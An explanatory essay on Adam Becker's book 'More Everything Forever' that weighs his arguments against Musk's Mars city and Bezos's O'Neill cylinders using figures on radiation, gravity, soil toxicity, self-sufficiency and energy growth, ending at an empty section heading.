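# Adam Becker's physics-based case against colonizing space

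## What does Becker argue, and against which plans?

Space colonization is the permanent settlement of people beyond Earth. Twelve people have walked on the Moon and several hundred have spent time in orbit, but no one has settled in space or travelled farther than the Moon's neighbourhood. Engineers and novelists have imagined permanent settlements for over a century. Today the best-known advocates are two billionaires with rocket companies, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jeff Bezos of Blue Origin, and a group of philosophers who study the very long-term future.

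Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks plans to colonize space and the ideas about artificial intelligence that go with them. Becker argues that people will not settle space, and that doing so would not solve the problems advocates want it to.

As a child, Becker assumed that humanity's future lay among the stars. The Space Review's *More Everything Forever* (2025), a hostile review of his book, quotes the last chapter, where he describes having been a *Star Trek* fan who believed that leaving Earth would fix everything: "But then I grew up." He earned a doctorate in computational cosmology, the study of the universe's structure by computer simulation, at the University of Michigan in 2012, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* He told Hendrix (2025), in the interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that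 he began the doctorate expecting to leave academia, and he went into science journalism. His training bears directly on the distances and energies involved in settling galaxies, but less directly on life support or radiation medicine, which matter more for Mars.

Basic Books published the book on 22 April 2025. Becker sent in his final edits a few days before the American election of November 2024, so the text predates Musk's 2026 changes to his plans. One chapter, "Dumpster Fire Space Utopia", is about living in space. Others take on AI, nanotechnology and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The Space Review explains that the space chapter depends on these other chapters because several of the people in the earlier ones expect humanity to spread through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the universe.

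### Three futures in space

Musk wants to build a city on Mars. According to Becker's *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, Musk has spoken of putting a million people there by 2050, with a rocket launch every day for years. The city is meant to be a backup for humanity, so it must be self-sufficient, able to survive if the supply ships stop coming. SpaceX explains the reasoning in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file before they first sell shares to the public. A civilization on one planet is exposed to planet-wide hazards, so the company wants "species-level redundancy" to keep humans from dying out as the dinosaurs did.

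Bezos's plan is larger and doesn't involve settling planets. Undark's *Book Review* quotes him as saying he "would love to see a trillion humans living in the solar system", more than a hundred times the Earth's present population. They would live in O'Neill cylinders, very large habitats built with material from the Moon and the asteroids, which spin so that people on the inner surface feel a force like gravity. Gerard K. O'Neill promoted such settlements in the 1970s, and his plans impressed Bezos when Bezos was a high school student in Florida. Bezos's main worry, as Becker reports it, is that a species confined to Earth would "stagnate", more than that it might not survive, and space offers room to go on growing.

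The third future comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. The philosopher William MacAskill set out many of its ideas in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. If future lives count as much as present ones, and each settled star system makes room for more of them, then most of the lives at stake lie far from Earth. The number of possible lives depends on the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

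Becker thinks the prospect of a distant future in space already distorts people's judgement about the present. His example, reported in Undark, is Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which argues that saving a life in a rich country probably has larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country. On Becker's reading, this means a person in Mozambique matters less than a person in the United States, because the American will contribute more to a "glorious longtermist future in space".

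Because the plans have different purposes, an objection to one may not apply to another. Mars's weak gravity is not a problem for a cylinder, which spins to make its own. A backup could be quite small if it needed nothing from Earth, but a society that must keep growing would outgrow Mars. Longtermists do not depend on either plan, as long as somebody's descendants eventually reach the stars.

### Where the plans stand at the end of 2026

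Musk now puts the Moon first. On 8 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon", in a post reproduced in FOX 5 NY's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon* (2026). He wrote that a lunar city might take less than ten years and a Martian one more than twenty. SpaceX would still start on the Mars city in about five to seven years, according to Arab News' *Musk says SpaceX focused on building self-growing city on Moon* (2026). Musk kept the backup argument, saying that the priority was to secure civilization's future and that the Moon was quicker. Not long before, he had been promising five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*.

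Musk's dates have kept changing since. Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that in July he hoped to carry tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, a figure he conceded was rather outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been there. That same month, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, he expected people on Mars within five years and thousands of them within ten to twelve. By early December, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), he expected the first Mars landing in five or six years, roughly when he had previously expected people to arrive, but with nobody aboard for safety reasons.

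What has become of 2050? Twenty years from February 2026 is 2046, so the new timetable does not quite exclude a million residents by mid-century. It leaves very little slack, though. Suppose that "thousands" means 5,000 people in 2038, the later end of Musk's July range. To reach a million in 2050 the population would then have to double about every 19 months. Ships can take the efficient route to Mars only about every 26 months. (This is a rough check on the dates, and neither Musk nor Becker makes it.)

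The goal of a million people on Mars remains, and Musk has a financial stake in it. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's prospectus includes a share award for him, potentially worth $600 billion or more, that pays out if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent human colony of at least a million people. Neither condition specifies a year. In the June version of the prospectus, SpaceX describes its planned lunar presence as a "stepping stone" to a civilization on Mars.

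All of this depends on Starship, the very large reusable rocket that SpaceX has been flying in tests since 2023. Jones (2026) wrote in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that it has now reached orbit but must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can carry out the Moon and Mars missions. One of the hard ones is moving propellant from ship to ship in space, which Starship needs in order to travel beyond Earth orbit. In February, SpacePolicyOnline noted that this demonstration had been delayed repeatedly.

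Musk's ambitions have come to look more like Bezos's. In August he told investors that robots would staff satellite factories on the Moon and that Starship would probably end up lifting ten million tons a year (Kovac, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). The next month he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow at enormous speed until it met natural limits (Rochefort, 2026, *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*). These are arguments about growth, and a refuge from asteroids would not need its industry to keep growing like that.

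The Space Review calls Bezos's plan for a trillion people in space a "(very) long-term vision". Blue Origin's nearer-term work is also on the Moon. NASA gave the company a contract in 2023 for a lander to carry astronauts, with a first flight due at the end of the decade, and has since asked both Blue Origin and SpaceX how they could go faster. Despite the turn to the Moon, Becker was still arguing against settling a "poisonous" Mars and building trillion-person colonies in March 2026, on the podcast episode that Miller (2026) describes in *The Real Reason Billionaires Want to Go to Space*.

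### Why space and AI share a book

Becker calls the belief behind these plans an "ideology of technological salvation", the conviction that technology can solve every problem, including fundamentally social or political ones such as conflict in the Middle East or polarization in the United States. In his summary of the book, he traces it to misread science fiction, fringe religious movements and racist pseudoscience. He described it to Hendrix as close to a religious faith that leads very rich people to believe their own interests coincide with humanity's. He said it gives them moral absolution and a sense of purpose, and promises an escape from every legal, ethical, biological and physical limit, including death.

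In that scheme, AI is the means of reaching space. Becker told Hendrix that the believers expect AI to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, and to "take us all to an interstellar paradise". A list of engineering obstacles will not trouble them much, because they expect a machine to deal with those. Becker therefore has good reason to treat AI and space together, since a critic who wrote only about rockets and radiation would miss the assumption on which the rest depends.

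He also finds the same evasion in both. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that future AI will solve global warming, and Becker says Altman therefore does not worry about how much power new data centres use. He says Musk has used the need to reach Mars as an excuse for neglecting worker safety at SpaceX, and Bezos has called the pursuit of a future in space the most important use of his fortune. The astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, whom Becker interviewed for the book, compares the idea of backing up humanity to a "Get Out of Jail Free card", in a passage that Undark quotes. Becker argues that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war are political failures that more energy or intelligence is unlikely to cure.

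Becker wrote about AI and space travel together, and Musk's businesses have since combined them. SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026, six days before the announcement about the Moon. In its prospectus, SpaceX presents AI as a way to speed up the mission to other planets, and it plans to start putting AI data centres in orbit as early as 2028. It also says there that it accepts "only the laws of physics as the limiting factors" on its work.

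### Impossible, unbuildable or pointless

If physics is the only limit, as that last sentence suggests, critics can't prove that a Mars city will never exist by showing that it is dangerous, expensive and far beyond present skill. Becker appeals to physics, but he also makes two other kinds of claim, and each of the three needs different evidence.

Becker's argument about growth rests on a physical limit that neither an inventor nor a superintelligence could get round. He told Hendrix that if energy use kept rising by 3% a year, people would need the Sun's whole output in little more than a thousand years, and everything in the observable universe a few thousand years after that, so "growth has to end". He also objects on physical grounds to Musk's idea of terraforming Mars, or making it more like Earth, by melting its ice caps with nuclear weapons, because the caps do not hold nearly enough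 frozen gas. This counts against one method of thickening the Martian air, but leaves open whether another could work.

Physics doesn't rule out other things, but nobody knows how to do them. Most of Becker's claims about living on Mars seem to be of this kind. There is "no plausible way around" the low gravity, the radiation, the missing air and the poisonous soil, he writes in his summary, and a million people could not live there "anytime remotely soon, if ever". Bezos's stations would be "staggeringly difficult and phenomenally dangerous to build". Claims like these can stop being true as engineering improves. The reviewer for The Space Review accepts nearly all the difficulties Becker describes, but accuses him of confusing what people cannot do now with what they can never do, and asks whether a Mars city today might be like an F-35 fighter in 1925. These are also the claims that a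 superintelligence, if anyone built one, would be most likely to overturn.

Becker also argues that living on Mars would not be worth doing even if it were possible. He told *Rolling Stone*, in remarks reprinted in Play Typer Guy's *If Elon Musk Wants To Live On Mars*, that Earth will always be the better option, even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the explosion of every nuclear weapon, or the worst case for climate change. He was not saying that "we'll never have the technology to live on Mars". Publishers Weekly's *More Everything Forever* describes the same argument in the book. A successful Starship flight would not refute this argument, because it compares Earth and Mars as places to live.

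Yet the book also contains the sentence "We aren't leaving the Earth", and Undark quotes another passage in which Becker writes that nobody will go out to live and raise families in space, "not now, not soon, and maybe not ever". Elsewhere in the book, he writes that a large city on Mars "probably isn't possible in the first place". That is a hedged engineering claim, and it is in tension with what he told *Rolling Stone*. "We aren't leaving the Earth" is a forecast, which could rest on any of the three grounds. If it rests on the judgement that Earth is always better, Becker can keep both statements only if he also assumes that people will not spend enormous sums, over generations, on something that is not worth doing.

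## Could a million people live on Mars, and would they be a backup for humanity?

Becker's case against living on Mars starts from four physical facts: strong radiation, weak gravity, almost no air and poisonous soil. Astronauts might put up with all four for a year or two. But people in a city would spend their lives there and raise children, and a backup for humanity would also have to survive without any help from Earth. Some of Becker's objections are therefore serious for a city even though they matter little for a short visit.

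### Radiation

Earth's magnetic field deflects many cosmic rays, the fast atomic nuclei that fill the galaxy, and its thick atmosphere absorbs most of the rest. Mars has no global magnetic field and very little air. On the StarTalk podcast episode *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, Becker said that people on the surface would therefore get "pretty much the same" radiation dose as people in space. He added that the hero of *The Martian*, an astronaut stranded on Mars, would die of cancer within a couple of years of coming home.

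NASA's Curiosity rover carried a detector that measured the radiation dose on the way to Mars and after landing. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the readings as 1.84 millisieverts a day in transit and 0.64 on the surface. (A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, the unit of radiation dose weighted by the harm it does to the body.) So the first claim is wrong by a factor of nearly three. The surface dose is lower mainly because the planet blocks the half of the sky below the horizon.

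The second is further off. Turyshev's benchmark mission has two 180-day journeys and a 500-day stay. An astronaut would receive 662 millisieverts during the journeys and 318 during the stay, or 0.98 sieverts in total. The astronaut in the novel spends about two months longer on the surface, so his dose would be roughly one sievert. Radiation-protection bodies usually assume that a sievert adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer, which would raise his risk from roughly 20% to 25%. The five-point figure comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombs, who were exposed mostly to gamma rays, so it may understate the damage from the heavy nuclei in cosmic rays. But most cancers caused by radiation take a decade or more to appear, so death within two years would be unlikely even if the true figure were several times higher.

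The trip would still exceed NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts, even without the stay on Mars. NASA calculates that limit from doses to the organs, so a detector reading is only a rough guide. A settler would have been a better example for Becker than an astronaut, because settlers would receive more radiation. At 232 millisieverts a year, the rate Turyshev uses, someone who lived unshielded on the surface for 50 years would receive more than 11 sieverts.

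Residents can shield themselves from radiation with enough Martian rock. Turyshev takes these doses from a published calculation scaled to Curiosity's readings. The depths assume solid rock, and loose soil would have to be nearly twice as deep.

| Rock overhead | Cosmic-ray dose per year |
|---|---|
| None | 232 mSv |
| 10 cm | 295 mSv |
| 1 m | 81 mSv |
| 2 m | 15 mSv |
| 3 m | 2.9 mSv |

A thin layer of rock increases the radiation dose because cosmic rays hit it and produce showers of secondary particles. Three metres of rock brings the dose close to what people on Earth receive from natural sources. To stay below 10 millisieverts a year, residents living under that much rock could spend about 272 hours a year outside, or 45 minutes a day. A full-time outdoor job would take more than seven times that. Becker seems to accept living underground as a remedy, since Biblioracle's *We're Not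 Going to Colonize Mars*, a review of his book, lists a largely underground colony among the things he describes.

### Air, soil and dust

The atmospheric pressure on Mars is about 600 pascals, 0.6% of Earth's. Water at body temperature boils below about 6,300 pascals, so Becker is right when he tells Duran, in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, that saliva would boil off the tongue of anyone outside without a spacesuit. But crews have lived on the pressurized International Space Station, surrounded by vacuum, since 2000, so the difficulty on Mars is keeping a million people in pressurized habitats without a serious failure. Turyshev calculates that a 100-square-centimetre hole in a 1,000-cubic-metre room would let out a fifth of the air in two to three minutes. A city would need many separate compartments, and people would need to reach the next one quickly.

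The carbon dioxide in the Martian air contains oxygen, and a NASA experiment called MOXIE has extracted some. Its peak output was 12 grams an hour, about a third of what one person breathes. A thousand people need 35 kilograms an hour, although recycling would cut the new oxygen required to well under one kilogram an hour.

The poison in the soil is perchlorate, a family of chlorine salts that made up about half a percent of the soil NASA's Phoenix lander sampled. Perchlorate blocks the thyroid gland from taking up iodine, which the gland needs to make hormones. *Potential Health Impacts, Treatments, and Countermeasures of Martian Dust* puts the safe daily intake at 0.0007 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram person would reach that limit by ingesting about 10 milligrams of soil a day if the soil were half a percent perchlorate.

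Becker overstated the problem when he concluded on StarTalk that settlers could not grow their food on Mars, because they could grow crops in water and keep Martian soil out of the food supply. To use the soil, they would need to remove its perchlorate. Turyshev describes an experiment in which heating imitation Martian soil to 470 °C, or washing it three times and distilling the water, removed nearly all of the perchlorate. Microbes were less reliable. They got better at removing it for three rounds and then almost stopped working.

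In Scientific American's *Can We Even Have Babies in Space?*, Kelly Weinersmith, co-author of a sceptical book about space settlement, says that a greenhouse to feed a million people would be the size of Singapore, which covers more than 700 square kilometres. Turyshev's intensive farm would need only 50 square kilometres, but on his assumptions its lamps alone would draw almost 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

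Dust is harder to keep out than soil. According to *Potential pulmonary toxic effects of Martian dust simulant*, the typical grain has a radius of about 1.5 micrometres, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In Turyshev's example, each person brings in 100 grams of dust after a walk outside, and one gram of it is fine enough to breathe in. In a room of 100 cubic metres, that gram would raise the concentration to a hundred times NASA's limit, and strong filtration would need about 46 minutes to bring it down to the limit. NASA set that limit for exposures of up to 30 days, so it can't be used to judge what a child could safely breathe for 18 years.

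### Gravity and children

Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, and shielding or filtering can't change that. Becker says nobody knows whether a woman could carry a pregnancy to term there, or how a child would develop. He told Duran that animal experiments would be very difficult without going to Mars, and asked who would volunteer to be the first human test case.

There is little evidence about whether mammals can reproduce in space. Mouse embryos have developed for four days on the space station, and rats have spent part of a pregnancy in orbit, but no mammal has gone from conception to adulthood away from Earth. In one experiment that Turyshev describes, female mice spent 42 days in orbit and conceived normally after they came home. Their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups, and their granddaughters still had a reduced supply of eggs. The cause could have been weightlessness, radiation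 or the stress of launch and landing.

The effects of Martian gravity on the body are easier to study than Becker suggests, because experimenters can imitate that gravity by spinning animals in orbit. Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, sent 24 male mice to the space station and kept them for about four weeks at zero, 0.33, 0.67 or full Earth gravity. After one death and one exclusion, each group had five or six animals. At 0.33 g, the fibres of the soleus, a calf muscle that works against gravity, stayed close to normal thickness. But the muscle weighed less than it did at full gravity, some of its fibres changed type, and the animals' front grip weakened. At 0.67 g, the researchers found none of these losses.

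Mars's gravity is just above the level that partially protected mouse muscle and well below the level that fully protected it. The result is discouraging, but it comes from adult male mice studied for a month. Turyshev estimates that a proper comparison of six gravity levels in both sexes would require at least 828 animals, and more to allow for deaths and similarities within litters. Such a rodent programme could take 10 to 20 years, and researchers would still need separate evidence on human pregnancy.

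If Martian gravity proved too weak, settlers could add to it by spinning in a centrifuge. Becker told Duran that a pregnant woman would have to live in one for nine months, in great isolation. He said it would need to be very big, because in a small one the head and feet feel different gravity, which causes severe vertigo. Children might then need it until they were grown. He called the plan unworkable.

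Going by Turyshev's figures, a rotating habitat on Mars seems possible but would be enormous. A ring turning twice a minute would need a radius of 207 metres to produce Earth's gravity, and its floor would have to bank at 68 degrees. At about that size, gravity at the head and feet differs by less than 1%. The rim would be 1.3 kilometres around, enough room for a neighbourhood, which greatly weakens the point about isolation. The ring would still have to keep turning for decades, with dust in its bearings and metres of rock overhead. In a stable population that lives to 75, about a quarter are under 18, so a city of a million might have to house some 240,000 children in such rings.

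### Thickening the atmosphere

Terraforming, or changing the planet itself, would solve some of these problems. Becker is right that the polar caps hold too little gas for Musk's plan. In *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars* (2018), Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards used spacecraft measurements to add up the available carbon dioxide. Vaporizing the caps would roughly double the atmospheric pressure, to about 1.2% of Earth's, which is still low enough for saliva to boil. Warming Mars enough for stable liquid water would take a carbon dioxide atmosphere with a pressure close to Earth's. Most of the planet's other carbon dioxide is locked up in minerals or spread through the soil, and Jakosky and Edwards concluded that present technology could not terraform Mars.

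More recent proposals try to warm Mars without thickening its air first. Robin Wordsworth and colleagues suggested in 2019 that sheets of silica aerogel, a very light, translucent solid, could trap enough heat to melt the ice beneath them. Samaneh Ansari and colleagues calculated in 2024 that tiny metallic rods, made from Martian minerals and released into the air at about 30 litres a second, could warm the whole planet by more than 30 °C. Neither scheme depends on the polar caps, so Becker's objection does not apply to them. They might make farming easier, but people outside would still need oxygen and a pressure suit, and gravity would not change. Thickening the air would be slower. Turyshev calculates that at a billion tonnes of gas a year, each extra thousandth of Earth's pressure would take about 3,900 years.

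### How many people does independence take?

Becker thinks a million people would be far too few to keep a city going once the rockets stopped coming. He told Duran that nobody can live on Mars as a hunter-gatherer, so the settlers would need a complete high-tech economy. He estimated that supporting one takes half a billion to a billion people.

He gave Duran no source for the range. Its upper end matches an estimate by the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who asked in 2010 how many people it takes to maintain the present level of technology. Yet another weird SF fan's *What Is the Minimum Size for a Planetary Settlement?* (2010) quotes his answer, 100 million to a billion. The higher number is roughly the combined population of North America, the European Union and the industrial parts of East Asia. Stross reached the lower one by considering how many specialists a technological society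 needs, in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Civil aviation alone might employ half a million, and even a field with only 500 experts has to train about 20 more every year. An opinion columnist discussed the argument in The New York Times' *Elon Musk, Mars and the Modern Economy* and thought 100 million was, if anything, too low.

These are informed guesses, but they don't estimate what a Martian city would need. It would need whatever keeps its people alive, the machines that make those things, and the parts for those machines. It would not need airliners or most of what a rich country makes.

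Estimates of how many people a colony needs to survive are much smaller. Jean-Marc Salotti's mathematical model, cited in *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), gives a minimum of 110. Salotti compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers have, so the answer depends heavily on how simply they can live. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) describes simulated colonies that started with between 10 and 170 people, and all those that began with more than 50 lasted. But the simulation covered only 28 years, and the researchers counted a colony as stable if it kept ten people. Limiting inbreeding would take more people. Turyshev calculates that about 390 people having children in each generation would keep inbreeding under 5% for 40 generations.

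Industry is much more demanding than genetics. Turyshev notes that 54 of the 91 space station drugs with recorded shelf lives last three years at most, so a city cut off from Earth would soon have to make its own medicines. He also assumes that each resident needs about 30 tonnes of equipment, of which 1.5 tonnes wears out every year. Delivering the 30 million tonnes needed for a million people would cost $3 trillion even at $100 a kilogram. If rockets launched once a day, as Musk has talked of, and each landed 100 tonnes on Mars, they would replace worn-out equipment for only about 24,000 people (calculated here from Turyshev's ratio). A city of a million would therefore have to make nearly all its own equipment long before it became independent.

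Robert Zubrin, the president of the Mars Society and one of the best-known advocates of settlement, expects industrial independence to take millions of people and many centuries, according to *How To Industrialize Mars*. Becker's estimate of half a billion people is probably too high for a society that aims only to survive, and capable robots could lower the number further. But even by Zubrin's estimate, Musk's city would have too few people and far too little time to become independent.

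### Would it work as a backup?

Becker also argues that the city would be a poor refuge even if somebody built it. He compares Mars with Earth after the asteroid strike that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Six hours after the impact, amid fires and heat that cooked animals in the open, Earth was still more habitable for mammals than Mars has ever been. Some mammals survived that day, whereas any mammal unprotected on Mars would die within minutes. Mars also gets hit by more asteroids than Earth. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) quotes a passage from Becker's book in which he says that staying on Earth would still be the better choice, because everyone there would probably die, but "without supply missions from Earth, everyone on Mars would definitely die."

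Becker's comparison of the planets is hard to dispute, but Martian settlers would live in sealed habitats with their own air and food, so the fair comparison is with people in similar shelters on Earth. This also supports Becker's case, because a shelter on Earth would have normal gravity, breathable air overhead, and a damaged but recovering world outside. It would cost far less to build, too.

Becker's argument is weaker for disasters that kill people but leave the planet intact. If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, the air and soil would be as good as ever, and Earth would still be a better place to live than Mars. But a self-sufficient Martian city could survive because it was months of travel away from the infection, and its people could eventually return. Becker may be right that Earth will always be the better option, but Mars could still serve as a backup as long as it didn't fail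 at the same time as Earth.

Distance would not guarantee that a Mars settlement survived a catastrophe on Earth. A ship could carry a slow-acting disease, and a war on Earth could spread to a settlement that depended on one of the sides. Isolated refuges on Earth would offer some of the same protection. Turyshev supposes a 1% chance of losing everyone on Earth over the next century, and a colony that takes 30 years to become independent and then has a 90% chance of surviving. Such a colony would lower the risk of extinction by 0.63 percentage points. If independence took many centuries, as Zubrin suggests, the colony would not lower the risk at all this century. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, defends spending a few billion dollars to reduce the risk of extinction, but leaves open whether Mars is the best way to do it. Delivery to Mars alone would cost trillions of dollars,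 so there is a strong case for funding cheaper protection on Earth first.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who is scathing about the whole book, objects to Becker's sentence about supply missions. He writes that any settlement will depend on Earth at first and will almost certainly outgrow that, so the sooner it begins, the sooner its dependence will end. He has caught a real flaw, because Musk's stated goal is a city that needs no supplies, and Becker tests it as a refuge by assuming that it still needs them. But Ćirković takes for granted that a colony will become independent. He compares it to a child who depends on its parents, but children grow up without anyone having to work out how, while a colony has to build factories faster than its equipment wears out. On Turyshev's figures, a colony that relied on a fixed flow of imports would stop growing and stay dependent, however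 early it began.

Jeff Foust complains in The Space Review that Becker goes from "not now" to "never". That criticism is stronger for some obstacles than others. It fits shielding, clean soil and oxygen, where engineers know what to do but can't yet do it at the necessary scale. It fits gravity less well, because Mars's gravity can't be changed, and if children can't grow up healthy at 0.38 g, settlers will have to raise them in giant centrifuges or not have them. Turyshev gives low confidence even to a first crewed mission between 2036 and 2046, and says that nobody can yet put a date on an independent population. That is enough to rule out a million people on Mars by 2050, but not to justify Becker's "never".

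Foust adds that much will depend on why people want to live on Mars and how badly they want to. On that question, Becker told Duran that Antarctica in the polar night and the bottom of the ocean are both far more hospitable than Mars, and people have not settled either.

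## Could rotating habitats house a trillion people and keep growth going?

Jeff Bezos shares some of Becker's low opinion of Mars. In a 2019 talk that Gizmodo summarized, he objected that Mars is far away, lacks Earth's gravity and isn't very big. He prefers the O'Neill cylinder, which a Princeton physicist proposed half a century ago.

### O'Neill's design

In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed pairs of parallel cylinders, each 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across. Inside, valleys of soil alternate with long strips of window, and mirrors outside open and close to make day and night. Food grows in a ring of smaller cylinders. The paired cylinders spin in opposite directions, so they can keep facing the Sun without thrusters.

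The spinning floor pushes people inwards, and they feel that push as weight. The effect matches Earth's gravity, g, when ω²R = g, where R is the radius and ω is the rate of spin in radians per second. With g at 9.81 metres per second squared and R at 3,200 metres, ω is 0.055 and one turn takes 113 seconds. Gravity is about 0.06% weaker at a person's head than at the feet. Children there would grow up under normal gravity, without the vertigo that Becker expects in a small centrifuge.

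O'Neill thought a pair of cylinders could hold anywhere from 200,000 people to 20 million, the most that conventional farming inside could feed. A trillion people would need five million pairs at the lower figure or 50,000 at the upper one, where residents would live in apartment blocks overlooking farmland.

O'Neill relied on the air, soil and steel hull to protect residents from cosmic rays. The hull and soil together weigh 7.5 tonnes per square metre, as much as nearly three metres of solid rock. Based on Turyshev's figures for Mars, doubled because no planet blocks half the sky, residents might receive around 10 millisieverts a year. That is a few times the natural dose on Earth, and more soil would reduce it.

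At that weight, one pair comes to nearly 10 billion tonnes. Starship would need about a thousand years to launch that much material from Earth, even at the ten million tons a year that Musk predicted in August. O'Neill planned to build the early colonies from lunar material and the later ones from asteroids. By his estimate of the asteroid belt's volume, five million pairs would use less than 2% of the belt.

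### Did the plan fail?

Housing a trillion people in cylinders would therefore break no physical law, and Becker's objections are mostly about building them and living in them safely. In his summary of the book, he also says the 1970s plans behind the stations were "later shown to be unworkable".

His evidence includes the mass driver, a proposed electromagnetic launcher for throwing material off the Moon or an asteroid without rockets. In O'Neill's version, magnets accelerate a bucket holding 9 kilograms of lunar material to 2.4 kilometres a second, fast enough to escape the Moon. At the acceleration he chose, the track would be about 10 kilometres long. The bucket then slows, releases its load and returns for another, and the launcher fires once a second.

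Becker writes of the "failure of O'Neill's mass driver" and says the necessary technological advances "simply didn't work out". Foust replies in The Space Review that the mass driver never failed. Nobody has built one at any scale, because it was meant for the Moon and asteroids, a point he says Becker makes only in parentheses. Foust blames the lack of progress on overly optimistic estimates of cost and difficulty, and on the Space Shuttle, which never provided the cheap transport planners expected.

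The history mostly supports Foust. O'Neill and his students built small mass drivers that worked. Law writes in *Where's My Orbital Habitat?* that NASA then asked for $5 million to keep designing mass drivers and life support. Senator William Proxmire, who had called the colonies a "nutty fantasy", persuaded his committee to withhold the money. NASA had also projected that a Shuttle launch would cost $10 million, but the full cost was about $1.5 billion.

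O'Neill budgeted $425 a pound, in 1972 dollars, to carry cargo from Earth to a colony as far away as the Moon. Adjusted for inflation, the Shuttle cost about ten times as much per pound just to reach low orbit (calculated here for a full load of 27 tonnes). A critic of the period had warned, in a piece republished by the National Space Society, that O'Neill's group was underestimating the difficulty and expense of its equipment at least tenfold.

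O'Neill was badly wrong about costs and dates. He expected the first colony by 1988 for $30.7 billion, a little less than Apollo, and a full-size one by 2008. But "unworkable" suggests that somebody found a flaw no engineer could fix, and Becker names none in his summary. Launch costs may yet fall below O'Neill's assumption. In *A Trillion Tons in Orbit*, Balkus (2025) reports estimates of $150 a kilogram for Starship, and perhaps $25 if it flies often enough. Balkus is enthusiastic about the cylinders but concedes that today's economies couldn't move so much material from the Moon and asteroids. He also quotes Musk comparing the project to building the United States in the middle of the ocean.

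### Difficult and dangerous

Becker has a better case when he calls the stations difficult and dangerous to build. O'Neill's first colony shows why, because people would have to live there while they built everything else. It was to be a pair of cylinders one kilometre long and 200 metres across, with 10,000 residents and a total mass of 500,000 tonnes. Spread over the hull, that mass is equivalent to about 13 centimetres of rock, and on Turyshev's figures for Mars a layer of roughly that thickness makes the radiation worse. Five tonnes of shielding per square metre would add about 7 million tonnes, fourteen times O'Neill's total. One launcher on his schedule would need about a century to deliver it. (These are checks on his numbers, and Becker's summary doesn't make them.)

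The full-size design has thin safety margins. O'Neill assumed steel cables working at 75% of the stress at which they would permanently stretch. If cautious engineers halved that stress, they would need nearly three times as much steel by his formula, because the extra cables also have to hold up their own weight. Steel that failed would fly off at more than 600 kilometres an hour, and the habitat's air would escape.

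Small punctures are less frightening because a cylinder that size holds so much air. O'Neill cites a calculation that it would take about 300 years to empty through one broken window panel. He expected a one-ton meteoroid to hit a given colony about once in a million years, and thought a good design would confine the damage. With 50,000 colonies, though, one of them would take such a hit about every 20 years, and with five million, about every ten weeks.

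Life support is further from a solution. In Do the Math's *2025* (2025), the physicist Tom Murphy points out that the International Space Station recycles less than half its oxygen and about 90% of its water, and depends on cargo ships that arrive every six or seven weeks. He adds that no sealed habitat has kept people alive for more than 16 months. Size would help here too. If every plant died in a full cylinder pair with 20 million people breathing, carbon dioxide would take about two years to reach the usual workplace limit of 0.5%, compared with less than two months in the first colony. Residents of big habitats would therefore have time to correct mistakes, but people would first have to learn how to correct them in small habitats.

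### Bezos's choice

Bezos's case for building the habitats is based on energy. In a 2016 speech quoted by Cascade PBS (2020), he said that if energy use grew by 3% a year, people would have to cover the whole Earth in solar cells in less than 500 years. In a passage reproduced by Fast Company, he argues that better efficiency would not prevent this because the 3% already allows for it. He concludes that unlimited demand for a finite supply leads to rationing and to grandchildren who live worse than their grandparents.

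He told Alan Boyle, a GeekWire journalist, that people in rich countries each use energy at a rate of 11,000 watts, while the human body runs on about 100. If humanity froze its consumption, he said, millions of people would never enjoy what his audience had. He therefore offers a choice, which Becker quotes in a passage of the book reproduced in *Thought for Today* (Bacchus, 2025): "Do we want stasis and rationing or do we want dynamism and growth?"

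Bezos's calculation is right, and even a little generous. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). Solar cells that turned a fifth of the sunlight at the Earth's surface into electricity would supply about 17,000 terawatts, and energy use growing at 3% a year would reach that level in about 230 years.

A new source of energy, such as nuclear fusion, would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Physics Today's *Running out of energy* (2020) is less pessimistic than Bezos about people's ability to invent new ways to produce energy. But after about 300 years of 3% annual growth in energy use, Earth would have to shed as much heat from machines as it now absorbs from the Sun, which would make it roughly 50 °C hotter. So Bezos has good grounds for saying that energy use can't keep growing on Earth.

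### Growth in space ends too

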